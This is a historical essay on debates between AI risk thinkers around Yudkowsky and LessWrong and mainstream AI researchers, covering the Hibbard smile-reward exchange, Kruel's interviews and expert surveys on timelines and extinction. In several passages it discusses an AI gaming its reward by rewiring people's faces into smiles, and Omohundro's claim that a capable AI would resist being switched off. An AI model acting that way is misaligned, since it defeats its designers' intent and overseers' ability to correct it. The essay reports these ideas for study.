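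A member called mormon2 objected that no academic would search a mass of blog posts for answers that belonged in a short paper, and that the institute could not build a friendly AI without academic help. Yudkowsky answered only that this revealed an "utter difference of working assumptions". He explained his assumptions in the video answers he recorded in January 2010, saying that saving humanity would come down, metaphorically, to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement", and that everything else was support for them. The institute hoped to publish more in academia, with Vassar and Anna Salamon in charge of that work. Yudkowsky described such papers as a way to attract money and talented recruits, rather than to let experts find his mistakes.

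Few LessWrong members seem to have noticed the exchange. In May 2010 one member found the panel's report through another website, posted its most sceptical sentences and wondered how LessWrong had missed it. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the report six months earlier, deep in a thread of about 700 comments. The member shared Yudkowsky's main complaint, having found nothing from AAAI that justified its position.

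### When to defer to experts

Hanson asked what an intelligent, neutral observer who could not follow the technical arguments should conclude. Such an observer could see each side's credentials, how long each had spent on the subject and how hard each had tried to engage the other. If this observer would be much less confident in Yudkowsky's conclusions than Yudkowsky was, then Yudkowsky must believe that his arguments were better than they looked from outside. Hanson did not claim that the panel was right, but he thought Yudkowsky should explain why the usual signs of a persuasive argument had not appeared.

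This drew on a mathematical result that both men knew well. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly continue to disagree. If one thinks an event is 90 per cent likely and the other thinks it is 20 per cent likely, each can infer that the other has evidence they lack. They keep adjusting their estimates until they match. Hanson granted that neither Yudkowsky nor the panellists were perfectly rational, but he thought that, by the same logic, imperfect people should still take one another's disagreement seriously.

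Yudkowsky replied that people do not become more rational by imitating the agreement that perfect reasoners would reach. He and Vassar had practised Aumann's procedure on each other. He said he would worry about disagreeing with someone who knew his arguments and took them very seriously, but the panel was far from meeting that condition. "They have no idea I exist," he wrote. He preferred an older scientific ideal, in which anyone with enough expertise to judge an argument asks even the most eminent authorities to show their work.

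Another member, komponisto, applied Hanson's reasoning to Hanson's own decision to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Most biologists thought cryonics hopeless or had never considered it. Komponisto asked why the panel's disagreement should refute Yudkowsky if the biologists' disagreement did not refute Hanson. Hanson accepted the comparison as a good test case. He said that contrarians are sometimes right, but that outsiders need a way to tell when, and most people cannot work through the details of every dispute.

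Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about Aumann's theorem, which requires each side to know the other's opinion and trust the other's reasoning. He was also right that the panel had published no reasons. But he treated this as evidence that the panel had done no analysis, and he could have checked. David McAllester's dissent had been on Lance Fortnow's blog since July, and an email to McAllester might have shown that at least one panellist had a worked-out view, and that it was closer to Yudkowsky's than to the report's.

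Yudkowsky's experience did not support his pessimism either. Norvig had talked to him, and Yudkowsky told Hanson that he rarely met researchers who knew of him, but that when he did, they often had interesting conversations. Yudkowsky's preferred rule, that people need to consider only arguments someone has clearly set out, also excused the panel, because it gave AI researchers little duty to piece his arguments together from hundreds of blog posts. Hanson slightly overstated how scattered the arguments were, since Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom's book was a compact statement from an academic publisher. But the book was about global catastrophes, and few AI researchers would have come across it.

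It is harder to say how much the panellists' expertise should have counted. Hanson thought that they almost certainly knew things about the future of AI that Yudkowsky did not, and that calling them outsiders to the subject was "hubris of the first order". Yudkowsky answered that Daphne Koller, a leading researcher on probabilistic models, surely knew more than he did about the future of her own methods, but that this did not settle questions about an intelligence explosion. The panellists' forecasts support him, since their dates for human-level AI varied widely despite their expertise in current methods. But he had no better forecast, and in January 2010 he declined to give dates, saying that it felt like pulling numbers out of thin air.

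Hanson suspected Yudkowsky of protecting his status, and Yudkowsky thought academics had every incentive to dismiss a topic that seemed silly. More usefully, another participant proposed working out how a competent researcher might come to make a snap judgment, by asking what false claims people had made about AI and what habits researchers had formed to avoid similar embarrassment. AAAI's 2025 report explains the field's earlier reticence in much the same way. JoshuaFox, another member, thought it must be possible to talk to some of the panellists, and in 2011 a LessWrong member began interviewing AI researchers.

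### Yudkowsky's opinion of academic AI

Yudkowsky respected parts of the field. When asked in January 2010 about the best books he had read, he praised Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Reading it had made him realise that AI had progressed much further than people gave it credit for, but that the results were so badly organised that someone with good taste had to collect them. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, had convinced him that the top people in statistics really understood their subject. He also admired the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work on causes and probabilities was his usual example of mathematics that explains something about intelligence.

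He thought much less of ordinary research. In the same answers, he said that many people wrote improvised AI programs because this was easier than developing a theory and brought them papers and prestige. He doubted that such programs taught anyone much about how intelligence works.

Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction between the best researchers and the rest on 28 September, in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The post is mainly about people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, then a tiny subfield. He ranked them above the average attendee of a mainstream AI conference, but below Norvig and John McCarthy, a founder of AI. He made an exception for Omohundro. At lunch during one such conference, he had sat with the head of a corporate project to build general AI, who turned out to be a creationist. Yudkowsky took this as proof that nobody had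 to pass any test before starting such a project.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that talented people had moved elsewhere. In the 1950s someone as able as McCarthy would attempt human-level AI because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 someone like Norvig understood the difficulty and did well in mainstream AI instead, so human-level AI attracted people who underestimated it. Yudkowsky feared that as a community these people would build on one another's partial successes until they had made something none of them understood, though he did not think them wicked or individually dangerous.

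The people he disparaged most were therefore the researchers who agreed with him that human-level AI was worth discussing, rather than the sceptics at AAAI. Those researchers' conferences were among the few places where he regularly met people who built AI systems. He also admitted that comparing himself with them when he was young had left him "way too impressed" with himself, and that he should have compared himself with Norvig.

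The post offers little evidence. Yudkowsky judged people by conversations and by whether their websites gave the impression of a formidable mind. He said that only a sufficiently able person could see the difference, which makes his ranking almost impossible to dispute. Some readers disputed his assumptions instead. One thought that general AI would come from gradual improvements to services such as Google search, and that fifty ordinary workers would be more valuable for this than one genius. Another reminded him that science is collective and that he might one day need the people he was dismissing.

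### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Yudkowsky's longest argument with a single scientist was with Bill Hibbard, who later criticised the AAAI panel's reassurances. Hibbard also thought that superintelligent machines would be dangerous, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to make them safe.

The exchange began with a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), which proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. The more intelligent machines would treat human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

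In a 2006 draft of his chapter for Bostrom's volume, Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of technical failure. He compared it to a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained the network on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and it correctly classified 100 new ones. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky had never found an original source for the story and warned readers that it might not be true. He then asked whether a superintelligence trained on smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

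On 5 June 2006, Hibbard sent his first email, *Re: Two draft papers*, to several public mailing lists. He wrote that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network, and that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do. He had also changed his design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness was and be rewarded when people agreed that it had got this right.

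Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day. He had chosen Hibbard because he wanted a published source, and described the column as an article in a peer-reviewed AI journal, although it had appeared in *Computer Graphics*. He argued that changing the algorithm would not help unless Hibbard could show that the new one avoided the problem. He wrote that a machine would not compare its code with its designers' intentions and reject the code if they differed. While the machine was weak, it could not make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would teach it that they did not count. By the time it could make them, it would be too powerful for anyone to correct.

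On 7 June Hibbard rejected the idea of permanently fixing how the machine recognizes happiness. He still defended reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and asked Yudkowsky whether it must fail at intelligence or at friendliness. He also proposed conditions for a fairer test, such as having the machine count dead people as maximally unhappy so that it would have no reason to kill unhappy people.

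In his next message, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a human smile, but argued that telling two things apart is different from sorting them into the categories that people want. Hibbard quoted the message on 15 June and replied that people broadly agree about what counts as a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same category. Yudkowsky had already objected that such a machine might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

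He returned to the subject with a calculation in *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides these images into those that fit and those that don't, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Training photographs rule out only the concepts that misclassify them, which leaves a vast number. Which of these the machine adopts also depends on how it generalises.

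Yudkowsky also argued in the post that making smiles the goal would be a mistake even if the machine learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a human smile. Once it was powerful enough, he wrote, the machine would tear off people's faces, fix them in permanent smiles and make endless copies.

Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) had accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face. Hibbard thought this showed a "preference for drama over reason". The charge fails against Yudkowsky's considered position, since a machine could tell a smiling human face from a picture of a smiley face and still have no reason to act on the difference. But Hibbard's reading was understandable, because the draft chapter had asked whether a network would confuse the two. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* was also needlessly insulting.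 It used Hibbard to illustrate that nobody needs a professional certificate to talk about AI morality, and called most people who hoped to build general or friendly AI "utterly unsuited to the task".

Six years after the emails, Hibbard (2012) admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that a machine that valued people's long-term satisfaction would change people to make them easier to satisfy. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about rewired faces but quite different from his argument about molecular smileys, which Hibbard still called wrong, though now moot. Hibbard did not credit Yudkowsky. He cited a 2005 book by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter and a 2011 conference paper by Daniel Dewey, who was then working with the Singularity Institute. He said that his own latest conference paper replaced the old idea.

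Few changes of mind in exchanges between the groups were recorded as clearly as Hibbard's. He did not say what had persuaded him, but the works he cited were the kind of formal publication that Hanson had urged Yudkowsky to write. Yudkowsky treated Hibbard fairly in one respect. He would not replace the 2001 quotation, because he found nothing as clear in Hibbard's later papers, but he promised a footnote linking to Hibbard's objections, and the finished chapter has one.

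### LessWrong's criticism of the institute

Other members besides Hanson also complained about the institute's isolation. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a member called multifoliaterose argued that Yudkowsky's more outlandish claims, including those about his own importance, put capable people off the whole subject. One commenter thought the problem went beyond public relations, and wrote that an organisation worried about AI should be "very closely in touch with AI researchers in computer science departments". The commenter added that the institute, unlike scientists who studied epidemics, did not have to satisfy reviewers and funders. Another member answered that the institute's staff were busy that week with the Singularity Summit, which was full of researchers on general AI, the people they most wanted to impress. Yudkowsky had ranked that subfield below the leading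 names in AI.

The thread also contains hostile remarks that a member collected from academics concerned about human extinction. One academic called the institute a cult built around a high-school dropout who had never written a computer program. Yudkowsky replied that he had written his first at five or six. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said he would rather have a few very good allies than many mediocre ones. He also emailed Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist he already knew, to ask whether it was harder to build a friendly AI or to settle a famous open problem in Aaronson's field.

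*Needing Better PR* (2011) is mostly about charisma and awkward videos, but one commenter noted that most relevant scientists did not accept LessWrong's views on AI, so an ordinary reader would have to trust their own judgment over the experts' to be persuaded. *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?* (2011) included a suggestion that the institute ask or pay independent experts to review its work. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2011), an outsider assessing the institute said that among people who should be better judges of its arguments, the famous ones mostly ignored them and the ones the assessor knew personally mostly disagreed.

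In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, asked readers for the worst examples of its arrogance in *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* (Muehlhauser, 2012), which drew about 300 comments. He began with an example from a friend, who said that mathematicians found it hard to take Yudkowsky seriously because he claimed great ability but had no technical publications. A commenter with a physics background recommended at least a couple of properly formatted papers a year. Another pointed out that Greg Egan, a science fiction writer, had co-authored research on quantum gravity.

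Muehlhauser agreed that technical papers would make the institute more credible, but doubted that writing them was the best use of Yudkowsky's time. A member called Bugmaster replied that many people regard publication as a test, because the best scholars in a field will look for mistakes the author has missed. Bugmaster warned that saying Yudkowsky had no time for it could suggest that he was already known to be right. Muehlhauser said he had not meant that.

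Most of this criticism was about how to persuade academics. Only a few members, such as Bugmaster and the commenter who wanted closer contact with computer science departments, argued that the institute might learn something from academics. Still, members made these complaints openly on a forum closely tied to the institute, and its director had asked for them.

### What forum comments can show

People wrote things on LessWrong that they would have left out of a paper. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not looked closely at a report whose authors he suspected of a snap judgment. That admission is better evidence of his attention to mainstream AI than any formal statement of his views could be. But comments are much poorer evidence of what a group believed. About twenty people joined the argument over Hanson's question, several of them under pseudonyms, but Bostrom and Omohundro did not. The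 participants disagreed about AI researchers. Yudkowsky thought the experts had never heard his case, Vassar thought most people accepted it once they understood it, and a member called timtyler thought academics were protecting their funding.

The comments were also written quickly. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he had quoted a published column rather than other researchers' emails and conversations because people do not expect an email written in half an hour to be judged like a paper. His own replies to Hanson deserve the same leniency.

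## Interviews and surveys of AI researchers

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who posted as XiXiDu, began emailing AI researchers and publishing their replies. He interviewed 37 people, according to the 2014 page *Kruel AI Interviews* from AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI.

Kruel, who was not an academic, had given money to the Singularity Institute because he thought it was doing important work. But he was not a firm believer, and he found Omohundro's paper on AI drives circular. He argued that anyone who starts by imagining a machine that takes every goal to its logical extreme has already assumed the behaviour they set out to explain.

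### Kruel's questions

Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, reproduces the request. Kruel addressed each recipient as "a noted expert", explained that he was not a journalist, and asked for permission to publish the answers on LessWrong. He offered background reading to anyone who wanted it, but the email itself did not set out the risk argument. The replies are therefore fairly good evidence of what researchers already knew about it. In their final form, his six questions were:

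1. By what year is there a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, if no catastrophe halts progress?
2. How much harder would it then be to build an AI substantially better than people?
3. Will AI ever overwhelmingly outperform people at academic research?
4. How likely is an AI at about a human professional's level to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years?
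5. How important is it to research the risks before trying to build such an AI?
6. If someone builds a self-modifying AI without proof that it is safe, how likely is human extinction within 100 years?

In earlier versions of his questions, Kruel asked about "human-level" intelligence and about making AI "provably friendly". Many respondents objected to both phrases. They pointed out that intelligence has no single level, since computers had long been superhuman at arithmetic but hopeless at tidying a bedroom. Kruel rewrote the questions during the series, so not everyone answered the same ones.

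By his own account, he also had no well-defined method for choosing people, and wrote to famous researchers, people he found by searching for technical terms, and anyone LessWrong members suggested. The list includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the historian Richard Carrier, none of whom worked in AI. Of the 27 people whose forecasts were detailed enough to use, AI Impacts classified 13 as mainstream AI researchers, 10 as artificial general intelligence researchers, and four as neither.

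### The answers

Twenty people gave a full set of dates. Their median estimates were 2025 for a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI, 2035 for 50 per cent and 2070 for 90 per cent. The table gives the answers of eight mainstream researchers and a ninth, Pei Wang, who worked on general AI.

| Respondent | Human-level AI (10% / 50% / 90%) | Rapid rise to superhuman ability | Safety work first? | Extinction |
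|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Hours 5%, days 50%, five years 90% | A little more money now, much more later | 0.01% this century |
| Pat Hayes, IHMC | Unanswerable | Zero | No | Zero |
| Hector Levesque, Toronto | No idea | Good chance | Watch for risks, as with any technology | Low |
| Tim Finin, Maryland | In 20 / 100 / 200 years | Hours or days 0.01%, five years 1% | No | 0.1% |
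| Michael Littman, Rutgers | 2050 / 2062 / 2112 | Hours or days near zero, five years 1% | No, proof is impossible | Near zero |
| Paul Cohen, Arizona | No date | Days to months, after a very hard first step | Not yet possible | Near zero |
| Kevin Korb, Monash | 2050 / 2200 / 2500 | Hard to guess | The key issue in AI ethics | No figure |
| Donald Loveland, Duke | 50% in 100 years or more, 90% in 200 | No figure | Worth trying, unlikely to work | 95% eventually |
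| Pei Wang, Temple | 2020 / 2030 / 2050 | Not convinced it is possible | Educate the AI instead | Possible, no figure |

Nilsson, one of the field's founders, answered the first question for machines able to do about 80 per cent of human jobs. He gave a 50 per cent chance of such machines by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance that they would become superhuman within five years. That makes the chance of superhuman machines by the mid-2050s about 45 per cent, yet he put the chance of human extinction this century at one in 10,000. On these figures, even if machines became superhuman, the chance of their wiping people out was below one in 4,000. Nilsson gave no reason for such confidence, and he warned Kruel that his answers might be hasty.

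Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, thought by contrast that people were safe from an AI takeover this century but that artificial minds would eventually replace them, which he regarded as evolution. He hoped humanity would last long enough to evolve into another type of intelligence or be taken over by one. Michael Dyer, who worked on language understanding, was certain that people would lose their dominance and would survive only if "our robot masters" kept some of them. Both men shared much of the risk thinkers' forecast but not their alarm, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how bad it would be for machines to replace humanity.

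Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran a well-known Swiss AI laboratory, put the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity at "Low for the next few months". In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said very rapid self-improvement was likely within the next few decades, mostly because some of his group's work seemed "almost there". His examples included the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the new version would do better.

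Shane Legg, who had studied at the same laboratory and co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was the most worried of the prominent respondents. He forecast a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028, a figure TIME later highlighted. Asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he said the chance might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent and that nobody had a good estimate. He named AI as his number one risk for the century, but he was wary of abstract safety work because he thought it was hard to make something safe before anyone knew how it would work.

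Alan Bundy of Edinburgh challenged the questions' assumptions instead of answering directly. Kruel's interviews with John Laird of Michigan and Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik did not appear on LessWrong. Kruel used the interview series to raise awareness of the risk, but Thórisson's institute, IIIM, promoted the interviews in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* as helping to "dispel some concerns and misconceptions".

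### Did the respondents know the argument?

Some of the researchers Kruel interviewed already knew of LessWrong or of arguments about AI risk. Nilsson had looked at LessWrong, called its goals "extremely important", and sent Kruel an article by Omohundro. Another researcher told Kruel he was surprised that none of the questions mentioned paperclips. Bundy knew what Kruel called the standard worry from his public debates with Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist who had popularised it. Peter Gacs, a computer scientist who had glanced at LessWrong, thought the site and the questions seemed influenced by Kurzweil's books, though he had not read them.

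Hayes's answers are the clearest case of a researcher rejecting an argument the risk thinkers had not made. He called extinction by AI "ludicrous", saying that a machine would have no emotional stance towards people and no lust for power unless someone built them in. The risk thinkers agreed that a machine need not have emotions, and Bostrom's pi machine gathers resources without any. Hayes came closer to a real objection when he pictured a superintelligence as an unworldly boffin that answers questions and has no goals of its own. If engineers built only systems like that, much of the risk thinkers' reasoning about goals would not apply. Laurent Orseau, a French researcher on general AI, considered a question-answering machine the safest design. But he expected that a machine unable to act would also be unable to learn on its own, and might not become as smart as people would like.

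The objections to an intelligence explosion were better. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman argued that intelligence cannot be "turbocharged by introspection". A machine can think up candidate solutions quickly, but it has to try them in the world to find out which work, and thinking faster doesn't speed up those tests. A commenter answered that a powerful enough machine might work out physics from very few observations. Both were addressing the right question, which was how much experimentation a superhuman engineer would need, but neither had evidence about it.

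William Uther, an Australian machine-learning researcher, made a related argument in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. He pointed out that a laboratory of 50 researchers is arguably smarter than any one person and can work on making better laboratories, yet there has been no runaway explosion of research labs. An anonymous expert similarly argued that a great many human-level minds had worked on AI for a long time without producing one human-level machine. A risk thinker could reply that laboratories cannot copy their best member a thousand times or edit how that member thinks. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist in the series, imagined making 20,000 copies of an AI and organising them like Google. The comparison with laboratories still shows how much of the case for an explosion depends on copying and speed.

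Uther also thought that AI would cause trouble less like the *Terminator* films than like the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom follows orders too literally. The risk thinkers held nearly the same view. He found this less worrying because such a machine "isn't trying to actively hurt humans", and he trusted an off switch to deal with the rest. He did not address Omohundro's claim that a capable machine would have reason to resist being switched off.

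### LessWrong's reaction to the series

LessWrong members were less interested in the replies than Kruel had hoped. One called an early round "a little depressing", and another discounted it, arguing that experts on narrow AI had no special authority on general AI. The same member admitted that he would have been far more frightened if Hayes had been a respected researcher on general AI. Someone else was more afraid of Legg than of the sceptics, because Legg understood the danger and was still enthusiastic about the research. Nilsson's reply won praise for its "sanity level", but another commenter said this seemed to mean only that Nilsson agreed with the Singularity Institute.

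After one commenter made fun of Uther's remarks on automatic programming (the commenter later said he was joking), another complained of a "complete lack of charity" towards the interviewees, who almost certainly knew more about the technical questions than their critics did.

Kruel drew most of the criticism. Some readers of *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* warned that his loaded wording might make researchers less receptive to serious arguments later. Others thought the answers about extinction were not very informative, because the respondents were unfamiliar with Omohundro's reasoning. Kruel replied that people with students and colleagues were worth reaching whatever they currently thought. He added that one professor had called the subject important and said he would now research it.

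The dispute reached LessWrong's wiki, where the page *Interview Series On Risks From AI* at one point described the series as "unreflective, poorly thought-out". The revision log includes a complaint that Kruel "took no care" to avoid questions likely to provoke disdain. The next revision removed the description of the series, with a note that members had been free to suggest improvements all along. Kruel defended himself on the discussion page, saying he had twice asked members to refine the questions, once before writing to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and had changed them both times. He considered the final questions "both neutral and to the point".

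Kruel had consulted people, as he said, but the critics were right that some of the wording invited ridicule. However, "provably friendly" was the institute's own goal, and it puzzled experts because the institute had not explained it to them. The edits don't show what most members thought of the series, but for a while the site's wiki contained disparaging remarks about a member's long effort to ask AI researchers for their views.

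### Muehlhauser's dialogues

Kruel rarely argued with his respondents. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, tried a more demanding format, exchanging long messages with researchers and publishing the correspondence on LessWrong. His correspondents included Wang, Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard. All three took human-level AI seriously, so their views were closer to the institute's than those of mainstream researchers were.

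Wang was designing a general reasoning system to work with too little knowledge and time. He told Kruel that nobody could make an AI provably friendly, just as the Wright brothers could not have proved aeroplanes safe before building one, and parents cannot prove a baby ethical before having it. He said that mathematicians can prove theorems, but predictions about the world are always fallible. Because the system would learn, its behaviour would depend on experience as well as design, and people would have to educate it.

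This was a real alternative to Yudkowsky's plan of getting a machine's goals right before it becomes powerful. The comparison with babies is its weak point, because evolution has shaped children's brains to absorb their parents' values, and a machine would need some equivalent before an education could work. The comparison with the aeroplane is also poor, because early crashes killed a few people at a time and taught engineers what to fix.

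In the dialogue, Wang told Muehlhauser that most researchers on general AI did not accept Yudkowsky's approach. He said they had ignored it because nobody had bothered to criticise it. This unusually frank admission from a critic supports Yudkowsky's 2009 complaint that hardly any academics had tried to consider his arguments. Wang went on to criticise the approach himself, in a venue friendly to the institute. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, replied there, but neither man persuaded the other.

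### The surveys

Academic surveys asked narrower questions of more people. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, part of a series that Ben Goertzel had helped to found. They asked when AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation, and when it would match a third-grade pupil, do research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and exceed human performance. The respondents disagreed about both the order and the dates of these milestones, and most thought even $100 billion of extra funding would bring them forward by only a few years.

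Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at an FHI conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on general AI in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living AI authors. Müller and Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

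| Survey and group | Replies | Median year (10% / 50% / 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baum and the Goertzels, passing the Turing test | 21 | 2020 / 2040 / 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 (41%) | 2028 / 2050 / 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom: general AI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 |
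| Müller and Bostrom: most cited | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: all four groups | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom also asked how long machines would take to go from human level to greatly surpassing every person in most professions. The most-cited group's median answer was a 5 per cent chance within two years and a 50 per cent chance within 30. Nilsson had given about even odds that it would happen within days, but few in this group seem to have expected that.

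The last question asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five long-run effects on humanity. On average, the most-cited group gave 20 per cent to "extremely good", 40 to "on balance good", 19 to roughly neutral, 13 to "on balance bad" and 8 to "extremely bad", described in the survey as an existential catastrophe. The general AI group gave 24 per cent to the worst outcome. The people trying hardest to build human-level AI were the most inclined to think it might end in disaster, though many of them had come to Oxford for a meeting that included a conference on its impacts.

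The survey's 8 per cent average is far above Hayes's zero and far below what Yudkowsky's view implies, which is that a carelessly built superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. MIRI later used the survey to argue against its critics.

### What selection and low response do to the numbers

A conference on general AI attracts people who believe that general AI is worth working on, and its attendees were the group most likely to reply to Müller and Bostrom's survey. They made up 20 per cent of the people asked but 42 per cent of those who answered. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, the same as the survey's overall median, while the other three groups' medians fell between 2048 and 2050.

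The most-cited group is the best guide to the mainstream, but only 29 of the 100 replied. About 15 of them gave 2050 or earlier as the date for an even chance. The replies alone cannot show why the other 71 did not answer. The median for all 100 might be about the same if those 71 were merely busy, but it could be much later if most of them considered the question foolish.

The refusals Kruel received suggest why some experts don't respond. One said he was a roboticist, "not a futurist". Another's employer did not allow such interviews, a third felt he knew too little, and a fourth thought speculation about AI was a waste of time and best left to science fiction writers. Only the fourth reason clearly suggests that the missing answers would have been more sceptical.

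Averages also hide disagreement. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* gives the most-cited group's mean dates as 2034, 2072 and 2168, all later than the medians because a few people named very distant years. About 17 per cent of the survey's respondents said they would never be 90 per cent confident of human-level AI, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages.

Even a survey with a perfect sample would show only what researchers believed. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found no sign that forecasts of human-level AI were converging and no visible difference between expert and non-expert forecasts. Armstrong worked at FHI, and the finding was convenient for people whom experts contradicted, but it weakened the risk thinkers' own dates equally. The paper also warned non-experts against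 confidently dismissing expert judgement.

Littman's predictions show how weak the basis for such dates can be. He had predicted a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050, and the solution of a famous problem in computer science in the same year. When a reader queried this, he explained that he had once plotted how quickly algorithms for a standard logic puzzle were improving. The time they needed grew as c^n, where n is the number of variables in the puzzle and c had been falling for decades. A straight line through the values of c dropped below 1 in about 2050, when the puzzle would become easy. He put little trust in the graph and apologised for being flippant. He had run a similar survey of colleagues at Princeton in 2001, and thought such surveys revealed more about "the mental state of researchers" than about the future.

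### Private answers and public dismissals

A researcher who dismissed the risk in public, partly to avoid embarrassment, might still have given it a few per cent in a survey. One expert told Kruel that he knew too little to express a firm opinion publicly, but added that "in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming". Kruel's respondents knew that he would publish their answers under their names, whereas Müller and Bostrom published results by group, so nobody had to defend their own figure.

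Interviews and surveys also used different questions. Reporters tended to ask whether people should be worried now, and a researcher who expects human-level AI in 2062 can truthfully answer no. In a survey about the long run, the same researcher has to estimate the risk as a number. An 8 per cent chance of catastrophe may sound small to a respondent but alarming to someone who reads it in a headline. Respondents did not say whether they thought it justified any action.

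Littman's opinions barely changed over the years. In May 2015, by then at Brown University, he commented in an article that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic, as quoted in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015). He had told Kruel the same thing four years earlier and had given a probability. He had also met the idea often in his own work, which the press remark leaves out. After every demonstration of his robots, someone asked him whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and he found that the question stopped all useful discussion. He wanted the public to know enough to ask better questions, so that people would not have to rely on scientists' assurances. He was no more alarmed in Amii's *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael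 Littman* (2025), where he said that people were in charge and "Programs are not in charge, they're programs".

### The old dates and current forecasts

Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved earlier after 2015, but not steadily. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences; its founder discusses the results in the Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The 2047 date is close to the 2050 forecast by the most-cited group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, although the 2023 survey used a stricter definition of human-level AI. The median respondent in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome,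 such as human extinction, at 5 per cent.

The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects such machines much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All the forecasters behind the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given only even odds of such AI before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. These are the judgements of a few people with a particular model of AI progress, so they cannot replace a survey of the profession.

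Among Kruel's respondents, Legg came closest to this view. He left his forecast unchanged at the end of 2011, and more than a decade later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he still expected general AI around 2028. Levesque had declined to give a year, but he said he would expect human-level AI within five years of machines matching a ten-year-old's reading comprehension. Language models could read that well by about 2023, which puts his implied deadline at about 2028 too. Richard Loosemore, a researcher on general AI, had been 90 per cent sure that it would arrive by 2025, which was too early.

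## Summits, meetings and debates in person

At conferences, in recorded conversations and on debate panels, AI risk thinkers and mainstream AI researchers could question each other and reply immediately, whereas the researchers who answered Kruel's emails rarely had to defend what they wrote.

### The Singularity Summits

Peter Norvig and Rodney Brooks gave keynote talks at the second Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute held in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007. Brooks was a professor of robotics at MIT and had founded iRobot. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, estimated attendance at about 1,000, while Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for Reason magazine, estimated about 600.

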